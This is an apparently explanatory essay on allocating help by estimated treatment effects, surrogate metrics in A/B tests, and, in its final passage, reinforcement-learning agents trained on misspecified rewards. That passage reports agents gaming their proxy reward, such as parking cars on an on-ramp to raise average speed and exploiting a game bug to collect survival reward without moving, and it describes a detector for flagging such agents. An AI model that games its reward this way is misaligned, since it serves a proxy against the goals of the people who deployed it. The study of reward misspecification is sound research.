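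No student's file reveals the type, but researchers can estimate the average effect among similar students, called the conditional average treatment effect. Let Y(1) be 1 if a student would file with the reminder and 0 if not, let Y(0) be the same without it, and let X stand for the student's recorded characteristics. Then:

τ(x) = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] among students with X = x

This equals the share of those students who need the reminder minus the share whom it puts off.

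### How a trial shows who gains

In a randomised trial, the students who got the reminder resemble those who did not, apart from the reminder. Write T = 1 for students who got it and Y for whether a student actually filed. Then:

τ(x) = average Y where T = 1 and X = x, minus average Y where T = 0 and X = x

With many characteristics, hardly any two students match exactly, so researchers need a way to decide which ones are similar enough to compare. A common choice is a causal forest, which Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, used on a trial of such reminders:

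1. The algorithm draws a random sample of the students in the trial and splits it repeatedly by characteristics such as age or grades. It chooses splits that make the estimated effect differ as much as possible between the resulting groups.
2. It repeats this with 3,000 random samples.
3. To estimate the effect for a given student, it gives each student in the trial a weight, based on how often the two fall into the same group.
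4. The estimate is the weighted filing rate of the students who got the reminder minus the weighted rate of those who did not.

The algorithm does not use a student's own outcome to set that student's weight. Otherwise it would tend to form groups around students who happened to file, and chance differences would look like effects.

The same trial can also score a targeting rule that nobody has used. Let p be the chance that a student got the reminder, and let π(x) be 1 if the rule would remind a student with characteristics x and 0 if not. Then:

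filing rate under the rule = average of [π(X) × T × Y / p + (1 − π(X)) × (1 − T) × Y / (1 − p)]

The formula counts only students whose treatment in the trial matched the rule, and weights them up to represent everyone. Suppose a trial of 1,000 students gave each a reminder with probability one half, and the rule would remind 500 of them. About 250 of those 500 got a reminder in the trial, and 120 of those 250 filed. Of the 500 the rule would not remind, about 250 got no reminder, and 90 of those filed. Doubling both counts gives 420 in 1,000, so the rule's estimated filing rate is 42%.

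Researchers have to score the rule on students whose data they did not use to build it. Athey and colleagues split the students into ten groups, built the rule on nine and scored it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had scored the rule on every group. They also used predicted outcomes to adjust the estimates, which reduces noise.

### Reminding students about financial aid

The trials covered students at City University of New York community colleges who had not renewed their aid by February. The control group got the college's usual emails, while the others also got texts and emails that urged them to make a plan and warned them what they would lose. In 2017, with 25,167 students at three colleges, the reminders raised the share who filed by the June deadline from 37% to 43%. In 2018, with 40,638 students at five colleges, they raised it from 38% to 50%.

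Athey and colleagues then asked what would have happened in 2017 if the colleges could have reminded only half of the students.

| Who gets a reminder | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| The half least likely to file | Less than a third |
| A random half | 50% |
| The half with the largest effects, estimated by a causal forest | 68% |
| The half with the largest effects, estimated by a simpler model | 75% |

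Sending reminders to the students least likely to file was considerably worse than choosing students at random. It would have raised the filing rate from 36.5% to about 38.5%, compared with 41.2% if the causal forest had chosen the same number of students. Across the whole 2017 group, the causal forest would have led about 680 more students to file. Some of the students least likely to file had dropped out of college during the year, and the reminders had less effect on them. Athey and colleagues suggest that a weak nudge works best on people who are already close to acting.

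The simpler model that did best predicts each student's chance of filing without a reminder, then assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of filing by the same amount. If a reminder raises a 50% chance to 57%, the same multiplier raises a 5% chance to only 6.5%, and a 95% chance to 96.2%. The model therefore sends reminders to students in the middle of the range first. It needs trial data only to estimate the multiplier, which is a single number, so noise affects it far less than it affects a causal forest.

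The 95% confidence intervals for the two best rules overlap (60% to 77% for the causal forest, 67% to 84% for the simpler model), and picking the best of several rules after seeing their scores slightly overstates its performance. The failure of the risk ranking is much clearer, but nobody could safely have predicted it without the trial, because it was plausible that the students least likely to file would gain the most. Ranking students in the opposite order, from most to least likely to file, did well and beat the causal forest when the budget covered a large share of students.

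Texts are cheap, and the trial found no evidence that they put anyone off. Even the best rule for choosing half the students gives up a quarter of the gain, so the colleges would do best to remind everyone. Targeting is useful here mainly if the colleges can offer a more expensive kind of help, or if too many messages lead students to ignore them.

### Keeping customers

Companies often use a model to predict which customers are about to leave, and send those customers an offer. In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) tested this practice with two field experiments. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Ascarza used the results of each experiment to estimate which kinds of customer responded to the offer, and compared targeting them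 with targeting the customers most likely to leave.

Targeting by response instead of risk would have lowered the share of customers who left by an estimated 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for “Retention Futility”* (2023). As in the student study, these estimates are drawn from the experiments. In some cases, sending the offer to the customers at highest risk made more of them leave.

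Giving resources to those at highest risk also gives people a reason to look risky. *In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management* (Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues, 2017) warns that if a company makes generous offers to customers who call to cancel, customers learn to call. A rule that targets customers whom an offer would persuade to stay is harder to exploit this way, because threatening to leave does not make a customer persuadable.

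If a company wants profit, an offer's effect on whether a customer leaves is still a proxy, because it leaves out the customer's value and the cost of the offer. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* trains a model to rank customers by the profit an offer adds, and reports that this made campaigns significantly more profitable than competing models did in two field experiments.

### Treating high blood pressure

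Doctors usually give the strongest treatment to the patients at highest risk. In *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach in blood pressure management*, Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023) tested this approach with data from two trials that randomly assigned 10,672 people to intensive or standard treatment. Intensive treatment aimed for a systolic pressure (the upper number in a reading) below 120, and standard treatment for below 140. They used a causal forest to estimate how much intensive treatment would reduce each person's chance of a cardiovascular problem within three years.

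Giving intensive treatment to everyone with a systolic blood pressure of 130 or more, the usual rule, reduced their risk by an average of 1.65 percentage points. Treating everyone the model expected to benefit reduced their risk by an average of 9.36 points. Inoue and colleagues found a similar result in survey data on 14,575 US adults.

The gap between the two rules looks too large. By the model's estimates, 78.9% of the people with a pressure of 130 or more benefited. If they gained 9.36 points on average, the other 21.1% must have been harmed by about 27 points each for the group's average to be 1.65. That much harm is very unlikely, since *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) reports that the treatment cut cardiovascular risk by a quarter overall in SPRINT, one of the two trials. The numbers could be right if most of the large gains went to people with a pressure below 130. But the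 same pattern appears when researchers use the same noisy estimates to select people and to measure their gain, because the people selected include many whose effects the model overestimated.

SPRINT also provides evidence for treating the people at highest risk, which works if the treatment removes the same fraction of everyone's risk. *The Effects of Intensive Blood Pressure Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* found that intensive treatment reduced cardiovascular events among SPRINT patients whose ten-year risk was at least 10%. *Triglyceride-glucose index, CKM stage, and absolute benefit of intensive blood pressure control* found little evidence that the relative effect differed between patients at different stages of linked heart, kidney and metabolic disease. But SPRINT's designers chose its size to measure an average effect, so it could easily miss real differences between groups.

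How well a risk score predicts benefit may therefore depend on whether it is based on the right disease. Inoue's review describes a randomised experiment in Oregon in which the people who gained most differed by outcome. Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, had no significant effect on blood pressure on average. But analysis with a causal forest showed that blood pressure did improve for some people, mainly those who had previously spent little or nothing on health care. A programme that ranked people by predicted spending, as the US hospitals did, would probably have put them last. For depression, the largest gains went to older people who already had many physical or mental health problems, so ranking by need would have worked fairly well.

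### The case for ranking by risk or need

Estimating effects takes much more data than estimating risk. Suppose a trial includes 1,000 students of a certain kind, half of whom get a reminder, and about 40% file. The estimated effect of the reminder on this group has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, so an effect of 6 points would be hard to distinguish from zero. The filing rate of 1,000 students who got no reminder has a standard error of only 1.5 points, and a college can estimate it from old records. The difference between the effects in two such trial groups has an even larger standard error, 4.4 points.

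Despite its large sample, the causal forest in the student study exaggerated the real differences it detected in how much students benefited. A predicted difference of 10 points in effect corresponded to an actual difference of about 5.5 to 8. In simulations, the forest did best when effects varied about three times as much as it had estimated, while the simpler model did better when they varied as much as estimated or less. Halving the sample put the forest at a further disadvantage when effects varied little. Athey and colleagues also cite Fernández-Loría and Provost, who found that ranking people by predicted outcomes can work better than ranking them by noisy estimates of effects.

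An organisation can combine the two kinds of ranking. The simpler model in the student study used a good prediction of risk, and trial results determined how it used that prediction. Without a trial, ranking by risk depends on a guess about who will respond.

Trials also take time, cost money and withhold help from a control group, and their results may not last. In New York, the average effect of the reminders nearly doubled between 2017 and 2018, though the second year included more colleges. Such a change matters little for a targeting rule if the same kinds of student gain most each year, but a single trial can't establish that.

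Even with perfect estimates of effects, society may want to help the people who are worst off rather than those who would gain most. Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied this choice between targeting by "deprivation" and by "impact" for cash transfers in Kenya. Suppose a transfer would raise one household's yearly income from 500 to 600 and another's from 1,000 to 1,150. The richer household gains more money, but the poorer one gains more relative to its income (20% compared with 15%). A planner who cares about proportional gains would therefore help the poorer household.

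Caring about the worst off does not by itself justify ranking by need, because need alone says nothing about whether the help works. If the transfer raised the poorer household's income by only 10, ranking by need would still choose it. A planner can avoid this by multiplying each person's expected gain by a weight that is larger for people who are worse off:

true payoff = weight for need × treatment effect

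Some people believe the worst off have a claim to help however little they gain from it, and would reject any formula of this kind. For anyone else, the weights make the value judgement visible and open to dispute.

### More places or better predictions

Whichever target a programme chooses, it can spend money on a better model or on helping more people. Perdomo compares the two with the prediction-access ratio:

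prediction-access ratio = gain from a small increase in capacity / gain from a small improvement in prediction

If the ratio is 10, adding capacity is the better use of money unless it costs more than ten times as much as the same-sized improvement in prediction.

The ratio follows from the formula for selecting on a noisy proxy. For normally distributed effects that average zero, the average gain per person helped is ρ × φ(c) / α, where ρ is now the correlation between predicted and actual effects. The total gain per person in the population is therefore ρ × φ(c). A little more correlation adds φ(c) per unit, and a little more capacity adds ρ × c, so:

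ratio = ρ × c / φ(c), which is close to ρ / α when α is small

For effects measured on a continuous scale, Perdomo's result is this last expression. If the programme can help 1% of people and its predictions explain 1% of the variation in effects, ρ is 0.1 and the ratio is about 10. Raising ρ from 0.6 to 0.7 would increase the total gain by about 17%, as would raising capacity from 1.0% to 1.2% of people. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone finds a job, the ratio is usually larger. With 1% capacity and predictions that explain 20% of the variation, the ratio is in the hundreds, compared with about 45 on the continuous scale.

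These results hold only if a large share of people would benefit from the help and the programme has too few places for all of them. They do not cover invasive medical exams, for example, which may prevent disease but can also harm patients through misdiagnosis. Perdomo also assumes that the planner knows the costs and can predict treatment effects directly, but the trials above show that predicting these effects is difficult.

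Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, apply the ratio to programmes that aim to find the people in greatest need. They measure success by the share of the worst-off group that the programme screens. If β is the size of that group as a share of the population, and predictions and outcomes are jointly normal, then:

share found = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) / β

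Here Φ₂ is the joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the population into a cut-off. The table applies the formula to a programme looking for the worst-off 10%.

| Share of people screened | Variation the model explains | Share of the worst-off found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 29% |
| 10% | 25% | 32% |
| 10% | 36% | 39% |
| 15% | 20% | 39% |

Screening 50% more people finds as many of the worst-off as using a model that explains nearly twice as much of the variation. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues take 20% of variation explained as typical of current systems, and prove that a small increase in capacity helps more than an equal improvement in prediction across a wide range around that figure. They call prediction a "first and last-mile effort" because it matters most when a model explains almost nothing or almost everything. In the example, explaining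 the first 1% of the variation raises the share found from 10% to 13%, while going from 20% to 21% adds only about 0.6 points. At the other end, screening exactly 10% of people with a nearly perfect model finds almost all of the worst-off, so extra capacity adds little.

Their data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, some at risk of long-term unemployment, showed the same pattern, although the data did not fit the normal model. Capacity had an even greater advantage for larger improvements. The comparison assumes that screening someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. It also counts people found rather than people helped, so a correctly identified jobseeker counts even if the training does not work.

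Both models also assume that the system predicts the right thing. If it does not, a more accurate prediction can make the allocation worse, as it did with the tax classifiers. Extra capacity helps even with the wrong ranking, because when the colleges remind more students, they miss fewer of those who need a reminder.

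## What if the real payoff arrives years later?

The colleges that sent reminders knew by the June deadline which students had filed. Most organisations wait much longer for the outcome they care about, such as whether a subscriber stays for years or a training course leads to steady work. Until then, they choose between options using early signals such as clicks, first-month revenue or enrolment.

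### Why early signals decide

Online platforms usually try out a change with an A/B test, which shows it to a random group of users and compares them with a control group. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 specialists from platforms and universities know about these tests. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 tests a year, and some run over 100,000. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less. Companies care about results over quarters and years, but they can't run that many tests for a year each.

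Early signals also show the effect of a change more clearly. Whether someone keeps a subscription depends on many things besides the change being tested, so a small improvement is hard to distinguish from noise. The effect on viewing time in the first week is easier to see. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025), a study from Netflix, gives this as one reason companies base decisions on proxies.

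Public agencies face the same delay. According to a World Bank blog post, researchers typically report how much an education programme raised test scores, but governments want to know whether the children will find better jobs and escape poverty.

Short tests disadvantage options that pay off late. Engineers' time and space on the screen are limited, and the usual allocation rule gives them to the changes with the largest early gains. A change that needs six months to pay off shows no gain after two weeks, so the team drops it. The company then never learns what it was worth, which is the selective labels problem again. According to Sigerson and colleagues, teams tend to end tests early when the results look very bad, so companies have less long-run evidence about those changes than about the ones that looked good.

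Some platforms tracked the effects of changes for months or years, and in three cases a short test would have favoured the wrong option. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it judged trashy or sensational, viewing had dropped by 0.5% by the third week, but by the third month it had overtaken viewing in the comparison group. Facebook removed signals of content quality from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When Facebook sent people only the notifications it judged relevant, they spent less time on the site at first but more a year later.

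An early gain can also come from users' confusion. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft test in which a button on the msn.com page that used to open Outlook.com opened the Mail app instead. The new button got more clicks at first, but its lead shrank rapidly each day. The researchers concluded that confused people had kept clicking in the hope that the button would work as before, and Microsoft stopped the test.

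Most of the specialists Sigerson and colleagues consulted thought such reversals are rare, and that researchers publish them because they are interesting. Reversals mostly occur in changes to content quality, in pricing, and in games that press players hard for money. Microsoft analysts reported in 2012 that they couldn't find a test in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the other direction. This is reassuring about changes that looked good early, but it is weaker evidence about changes that looked bad, because companies seldom run those long enough to see a recovery.

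An allocation can also be wrong when no effect changes sign. At Pinterest, adding notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. At the music service Pandora, the effect of changing the number of adverts could more than double between two months and a year. If a company can launch only one of two changes, and the gain from one fades from 7% to 2.5% while the gain from the other grows from 3% to 6%, the company will pick the worse one if it relies on a short test.

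### How Google measured what users learn about adverts

Google faced this problem with its search adverts. Showing more of them brings in more money today, but users who see many poor adverts may learn to ignore them all. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how their team at Google measured this tendency, which they call ads blindness, and its opposite, ads sightedness.

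Simply running an A/B test for longer did not work. The difference between users who see more adverts and users who see fewer is mostly the immediate effect of the extra adverts, which shifts with the season and with other updates to the system. These shifts can be larger than the learned effect. The team solved the problem by changing the experiment:

1. It randomly assigned browsers to the current system, A, or a changed one, B, and kept them there, usually for about three months.
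2. Afterwards it showed both groups the same thing. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned during the test.
3. To get results sooner, it also drew a new random group of browsers each day from those that normally saw A, and showed them B for that day only.
4. It compared this new group with the users who had seen B all along. Both saw the same page on the same day, and only their histories differed.

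So on any day:

learned effect = click rate of users shown B from the start − click rate of users shown B only today

Google ran this for ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts. In each group, users' willingness to click drifted towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at a similar speed in all ten. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper behind the post, reports that the quality of the adverts users had already seen or clicked drove the change. Quality here means how relevant the adverts were and how good the pages they led to were.

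An invented example shows what such a curve does to a short test. Suppose B shows 20% more adverts, and users gradually become 20% less likely to click on each one:

drop in click rate after *t* days = 20% × (1 − e^(−t/60))

| Time since the change | Drop in click rate | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | +20% |
| 2 weeks | 4.2% | +15% |
| 3 months | 15.5% | +1.4% |
| Long run | 20% | −4% |

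A two-week test would show a large gain, and even a three-month test would show a small one. Revenue falls below its old level after about 108 days. The early gains and later losses cancel out after about a year, and from then on the extra adverts cost the company 4% of its revenue. Because the speed of learning is known in this example, an analyst could divide the 4.2% drop by the 21% of learning complete at two weeks and predict the final 20% drop. But this would also multiply any measurement error by nearly five.

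Google found strong learned effects on smartphones, so over two years it cut the number of adverts in its mobile search results by about half. In 2011 it had already changed the auction that decides which adverts appear, so that it took account of their long-term effect on users. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes similar experiments at LinkedIn, which has to balance revenue against engagement in its news feed, on how members' behaviour changes with the adverts they see.

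Google observed the change in clicking directly. The effect on its business is less certain, because Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut in mobile adverts was good for users and for business but give no revenue figures. They conclude that it is misguided to think more adverts always mean more money, which is weaker than claiming that fewer adverts are always better.

The team also built a model that predicts the learned effect from the quality of the adverts, and used it to judge ordinary short tests. Each long study supplied only one data point, so the team had to keep the model simple. It worked for changes in which adverts appeared, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict.

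### The surrogate index

A surrogate is an early outcome used to predict a later one. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) show how to combine several surrogates into one estimate of a long-term effect, using two sets of data. The first is old records of people's early and late outcomes, which need not show who received any treatment. The second is a new experiment that records who received the treatment and everyone's early outcomes, but the late outcomes have not happened yet.

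Write M for the early outcomes, Y for the late one, and T = 1 for people who received the treatment. The method has three steps:

1. In the old records, estimate h(m), the average late outcome among people whose early outcomes were m. This prediction is the surrogate index.
2. In the new experiment, calculate h(M) for each person from that person's early outcomes.
3. Subtract the average h(M) of the control group from the average h(M) of the treated group.

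The result equals the treatment's effect on Y under certain assumptions, which appear one at a time in the derivation. For the treated group:

average Y = average of [mean Y given M and T = 1], which is always true

= average of [mean Y given M], if the treatment affects Y only through M

= average of h(M), if M predicts Y in the experiment as it did in the old records

The same steps apply to the control group, and subtracting its result from the treatment group's gives the effect. The assumption in the second line is called surrogacy, and the one in the third is called comparability. The method also needs the experiment to be randomised, or the two groups to be alike after adjusting for known characteristics. Recorded characteristics, such as age, can go into h alongside the early outcomes. Athey, Chetty and colleagues prove that an analyst who has only these two datasets can't test whether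 these assumptions all hold.

If h is a straight-line formula with coefficients γ₁ and γ₂, the index is a weighted sum of early effects:

effect on Y = γ₁ × (effect on M₁) + γ₂ × (effect on M₂)

Suppose a news site's old records show that revenue from a reader can be estimated from their clicks and active days in the first week. Over the following year, it is about 20 + 0.5 × clicks + 6 × active days. The site tests two changes and can adopt only one.

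| Change | Effect on clicks | Effect on active days | Predicted effect on yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational headlines | +4 | −0.5 | 2 − 3 = −1.0 |
| Longer articles | −1 | +0.4 | −0.5 + 2.4 = +1.9 |

A site that goes by clicks would choose the sensational headlines and lose 1 per reader. The index favours the longer articles.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, the county where GAIN was thought to have worked best, a trial randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the share of people in work each quarter by 6.4 percentage points on average. The researchers set aside Riverside's nine-year results and tried to predict them from early results there and the records of 13,725 people in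 three other places.

| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far | Surrogate index's estimate of the nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index estimated the programme's benefit almost exactly, while an agency that assumed the early effect would last would have overestimated it by more than 80%. This is encouraging, partly because Riverside pushed people to take any job quickly, while the other places put more emphasis on training. But with only one or two quarters of data the index was far too low, and researchers needed the nine-year data to know that six quarters were enough. Athey, Chetty and colleagues therefore propose a library of indices that researchers have checked against long-term results, so that a later programme of the same kind could use one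 without waiting nine years.

### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, an action improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome it stands for. Bing once deliberately showed some users less relevant search results. They put more effort into refining their queries to finish the same task, so a metric that counts queries would probably have shown an improvement. But they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

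The paradox can arise because the action affects the outcome by a route that the early outcomes miss. Let δ be the effect that travels by such a route:

true effect = γ₁ × (effect on M₁) + γ₂ × (effect on M₂) + δ

Suppose the news site sends readers daily notifications, which add one click and one active day in the first week. The index predicts a gain of 6.5. If the notifications also annoy people into cancelling later, for a loss of 9 per reader over the year, the true effect is −2.5. No analysis of the first week's data could reveal this harm, because it appears only afterwards.

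Optimising the surrogate makes this more likely. Sigerson and colleagues report an example from one of their specialists, in which past tests show that engagement after seven days predicts engagement after sixty. A team then raises the seven-day figure by sending every user a notification on the seventh day, and the old relationship no longer holds. Athey, Chetty and colleagues similarly note that clickbait adverts raise clicks without raising interest in the product. They recommend using several early outcomes, such as clicks and time spent on the seller's website, because an action with no real effect is less likely to raise all of them.

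A hidden common cause can also make the index wrong, even if the action has no other route to the outcome. Readers with a lot of free time visit more often in the first week and stay subscribed for longer, so the old records exaggerate the value of an extra active day. If the real value is 2 instead of 6, the sensational headlines gain 2 − 1 = 1 per reader and the longer articles gain −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3. The index gave the headlines the wrong sign and picked the wrong change. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such confounding leads to overestimates of long-term effects and can produce the paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to cases with unobserved confounding.

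Pandora's experience suggests that the problem is serious in practice. In an experiment described in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024), the company varied the number of adverts for random groups of listeners for 21 months. According to Sigerson and colleagues, estimates of the same effects from ordinary usage data, made with a range of standard statistical methods, were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. In *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020), Kallus and Mao say that strong surrogate conditions "almost always fail in practice". They use surrogates only to add precision where researchers have observed at least some of the late outcomes.

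Averages can also produce the paradox. Suppose a change adds four visits a month for the half of readers who come every day and removes two for the half who rarely come. Average visits rise by one, but if the daily readers would have stayed anyway and the occasional ones drift away, revenue falls. A surrogate index can catch this if it fits a curve instead of a straight line, because in the old records a lost visit will predict a much larger drop in revenue for an occasional reader than for a daily one.

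The index's narrow margins of error can hide all of these problems. An index built from a few early outcomes varies less from person to person than the late outcome does, so its estimates look precise. In the GAIN study, the six-quarter estimate had a standard error of 0.6 points, compared with 1.2 for the nine-year experimental estimate. The smaller figure covers only statistical noise, not the chance that surrogacy or comparability is false.

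### Checking early decisions against later results

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked how often early data at Netflix would have led to the same decision as later data. For 1,098 versions of the product, they used the first 14 days of data on a measure to predict each version's effect on that measure at 63 days. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the 63-day data about 95% of the time, but they identified only 65% to 79% of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day data.

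The two results are compatible because most versions have no clear effect, and the early prediction and the later data easily agree on those. Suppose 100 of 1,000 versions deserve a launch, and the early prediction finds 70 of them and wrongly picks 20 others. It agrees with the later data in 950 cases, or 95%, but misses 30 of the 100 winners. Like a hit rate, the agreement rate doesn't measure how much the missed winners were worth. The study covers about two months, so it can't show whether two weeks of data would predict results after two years.

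*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a longer horizon to study which customers a company should target. After the first month, the surrogate index gave estimates of the average effect that were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. Targeting customers based on their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. Targeting based on the index was similar to targeting based on the true 18-month outcome, but Sigerson and colleagues point out that this comparison had little statistical power, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

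### Netflix's study of 123 tests

Chou and colleagues asked which rule for launching changes would have earned Netflix the most. The company has a long-term measure that it most wants to improve, which it calls its north star metric, and it decides tests with proxies. The researchers took 123 past tests of ways to increase engagement, such as better recommendations, and compared three rules:

1. Launch the version with the largest statistically significant gain on the existing proxy.
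2. Launch the version with the largest statistically significant gain on a new proxy, which combines several metrics.
3. Launch the version with the largest gain on the new proxy, provided that its gain on either proxy is statistically significant.

The obvious way to score a rule, adding up the measured gains of the versions it picks in old tests, overstates those gains because some versions win by luck. In one test, the group that saw a new version might happen to include more keen viewers, who watch more and keep their subscriptions for longer. The proxy and the north star metric then rise together, even though the version had no effect. Sigerson and colleagues describe a demonstration in which analysts randomly shuffle the group labels of old tests, so that no real effects remain, and still find strong relationships between metrics across tests.

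If the effects are normally distributed with an average of zero, and the rule launches any version that seems to improve the proxy, then:

true gain is proportional to C / D, apparent gain is proportional to (C + N) / D

C is the covariance between the true effects on the proxy and on the north star metric, N is the covariance between the errors in measuring them, and D is the spread of the measured effects on the proxy. In the standard settings of the Netflix simulation, with a million users per version, C and N both equal 8 × 10⁻⁷, so the apparent gain is double the true one. A proxy with the same spread but no true relationship to the north star metric would have C = 0. If its errors had a correlation of 0.9 with those of the north star metric, N would be 18 × 10⁻⁷, and it would look better than the good proxy, whose C and N add up to 16 × 10⁻⁷. Adding more old tests would not reduce this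 bias, which shrinks only when each test has more users.

To avoid the bias, Chou and colleagues used most of each test's users to choose the winning version and the rest to measure its gain, so luck in the first group could not inflate the result. The financial-aid study split its students in a similar way.

Both new rules did better than the existing one. Under the third rule, the 123 tests would have improved the north star metric by an estimated 33% more than under the existing rule. The researchers report p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, so a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in twelve if the rules were equally good. The third rule looked far better than the second before the correction, but about equal to it afterwards.

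The 33% is an estimate of what the new rule would have gained in past tests. Netflix adopted the rule and had calculated the new proxy for 257 tests by February 2025, but the study does not report the actual gain. The estimate also uses effects on the north star metric measured during the tests, not customers' behaviour years later. The new proxy's weights came from a separate analysis of past tests, and if that included some of the same 123, the estimate is probably a little too high. Netflix considered the evidence good enough because the new rule was easy to introduce.

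### Choosing a proxy in 2025 and 2026

The formula for the true gain also explains why no single proxy is best for every test. If *s* is the variance of the true effects on a metric and *n* is the variance of the errors in measuring them, the gain from launching whatever seems to improve that metric is proportional to:

ρ × √(s / (s + n))

Here ρ is the correlation between the metric's true effects and those on the long-term outcome. The formula gives a score of 1 for a company that knows every true effect. Suppose a proxy has a ρ of 0.6 and, in a small test, its *s* equals its *n*. The long-term outcome has a ρ of 1, but in the same test its *s* is a tenth of its *n*. Deciding by the proxy scores 0.42, and deciding by the outcome scores 0.30. With twenty times as many users, the proxy scores 0.59 and the outcome 0.82. Sigerson and colleagues cite *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*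 (2026) for the general point that larger tests can rely on metrics that are less sensitive but better aligned with the long-term goal.

*PROXIMA* (2026) calls a proxy reliable if its effects correlate with long-term effects across past tests, it leads to the same launch decision as the long-term effects in most of those tests, and both conditions hold for every group of users. The last condition guards against the problem with averages described above.

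The specialists in *Evaluating for the Long Term* found it hard to improve on the simplest option, measuring the long-term outcome itself over a short period. This works badly when the outcome is rare, such as a holiday booking, or when early revenue comes at the expense of engagement. They were sceptical of complicated indices because managers stop trusting a number if nobody can explain why it changed.

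They preferred to learn the weights from past experiments instead of ordinary usage data, since randomisation removes hidden common causes. But this takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and most companies have too few. An index learned from tests of notifications may also mislead for tests of ranking. Permanent holdouts, groups of users whom a company leaves out of its changes for years, can supply some of the evidence, though companies usually reserve them for their most important changes. Even a few long experiments can show whether an existing index is accurate.

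A permanent change breaks the surrogacy assumption by definition. A new ranking algorithm keeps affecting users after a two-week test ends, so its later effects can't all pass through what they did in those two weeks. Some methods assume that people's behaviour in each period depends on the previous period in a stable way, and project that pattern forwards. The algorithm may also change as engineers update it or it learns from new data. A two-week test includes only people who used the platform in those two weeks, so it doesn't measure how the change would affect those who visit too rarely to be included.

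## Do AI agents that manage resources make the same mistake?

The systems described so far score each case, and an allocation rule then uses the scores to distribute resources. An AI agent takes an action, observes the result and acts again, often thousands of times, so a flaw in its objective affects every later step. Agents that researchers trained on a flawed reward made the same mistake as the tax classifiers, and some did far more damage. Agents built on language models now run small simulated and real shops. They have also passed up easy profits, but a narrow metric explains only some of their losses.

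### Training on a slightly wrong reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The reward is usually a proxy, because few goals can be written exactly as a formula. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine slightly wrong rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the video game Riverraid. They trained agents on these proxies and scored them on the intended rewards.

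They repeated this with agents of different capability, which they varied mostly by changing the size of the neural network. Larger networks usually earned more of the wrong reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell sharply once the network passed a certain size.

One of the sudden drops happened on a simulated highway with an on-ramp, where the agent controlled a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge by slowing the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Suppose 20 cars are travelling on the highway at 30 metres per second, and letting two more merge slows everyone to 25. The average speed is 25 if the two cars merge and 27.3 if they stay parked, so the reward favours parking even though those two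 cars never arrive. Testing only small networks would not have revealed this problem.

The pandemic case is less clearly a failure. The reward counted health and the economy but left out the political consequences of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before intensive care wards filled up, and so kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward penalises restrictions that the public may resent when there is little visible illness, and many people would call the networks' approach good policy.

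In the other four cases, more capable agents did no harm. In one Riverraid case, agents earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, but the true reward was the game score. Better agents survived longer, passed more checkpoints and scored more points. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of a level, which let them collect the survival reward without moving.

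A city or a hospital often can't observe the true reward, so Pan and colleagues tested whether a detector could flag bad agents without it. The detector measured how differently a new agent and a trusted agent would act in the same situations. People had checked the trusted agent and found it acceptable but not outstanding. The test covered 74 agents in five sets, and one of the researchers had labelled 38 of them problematic.

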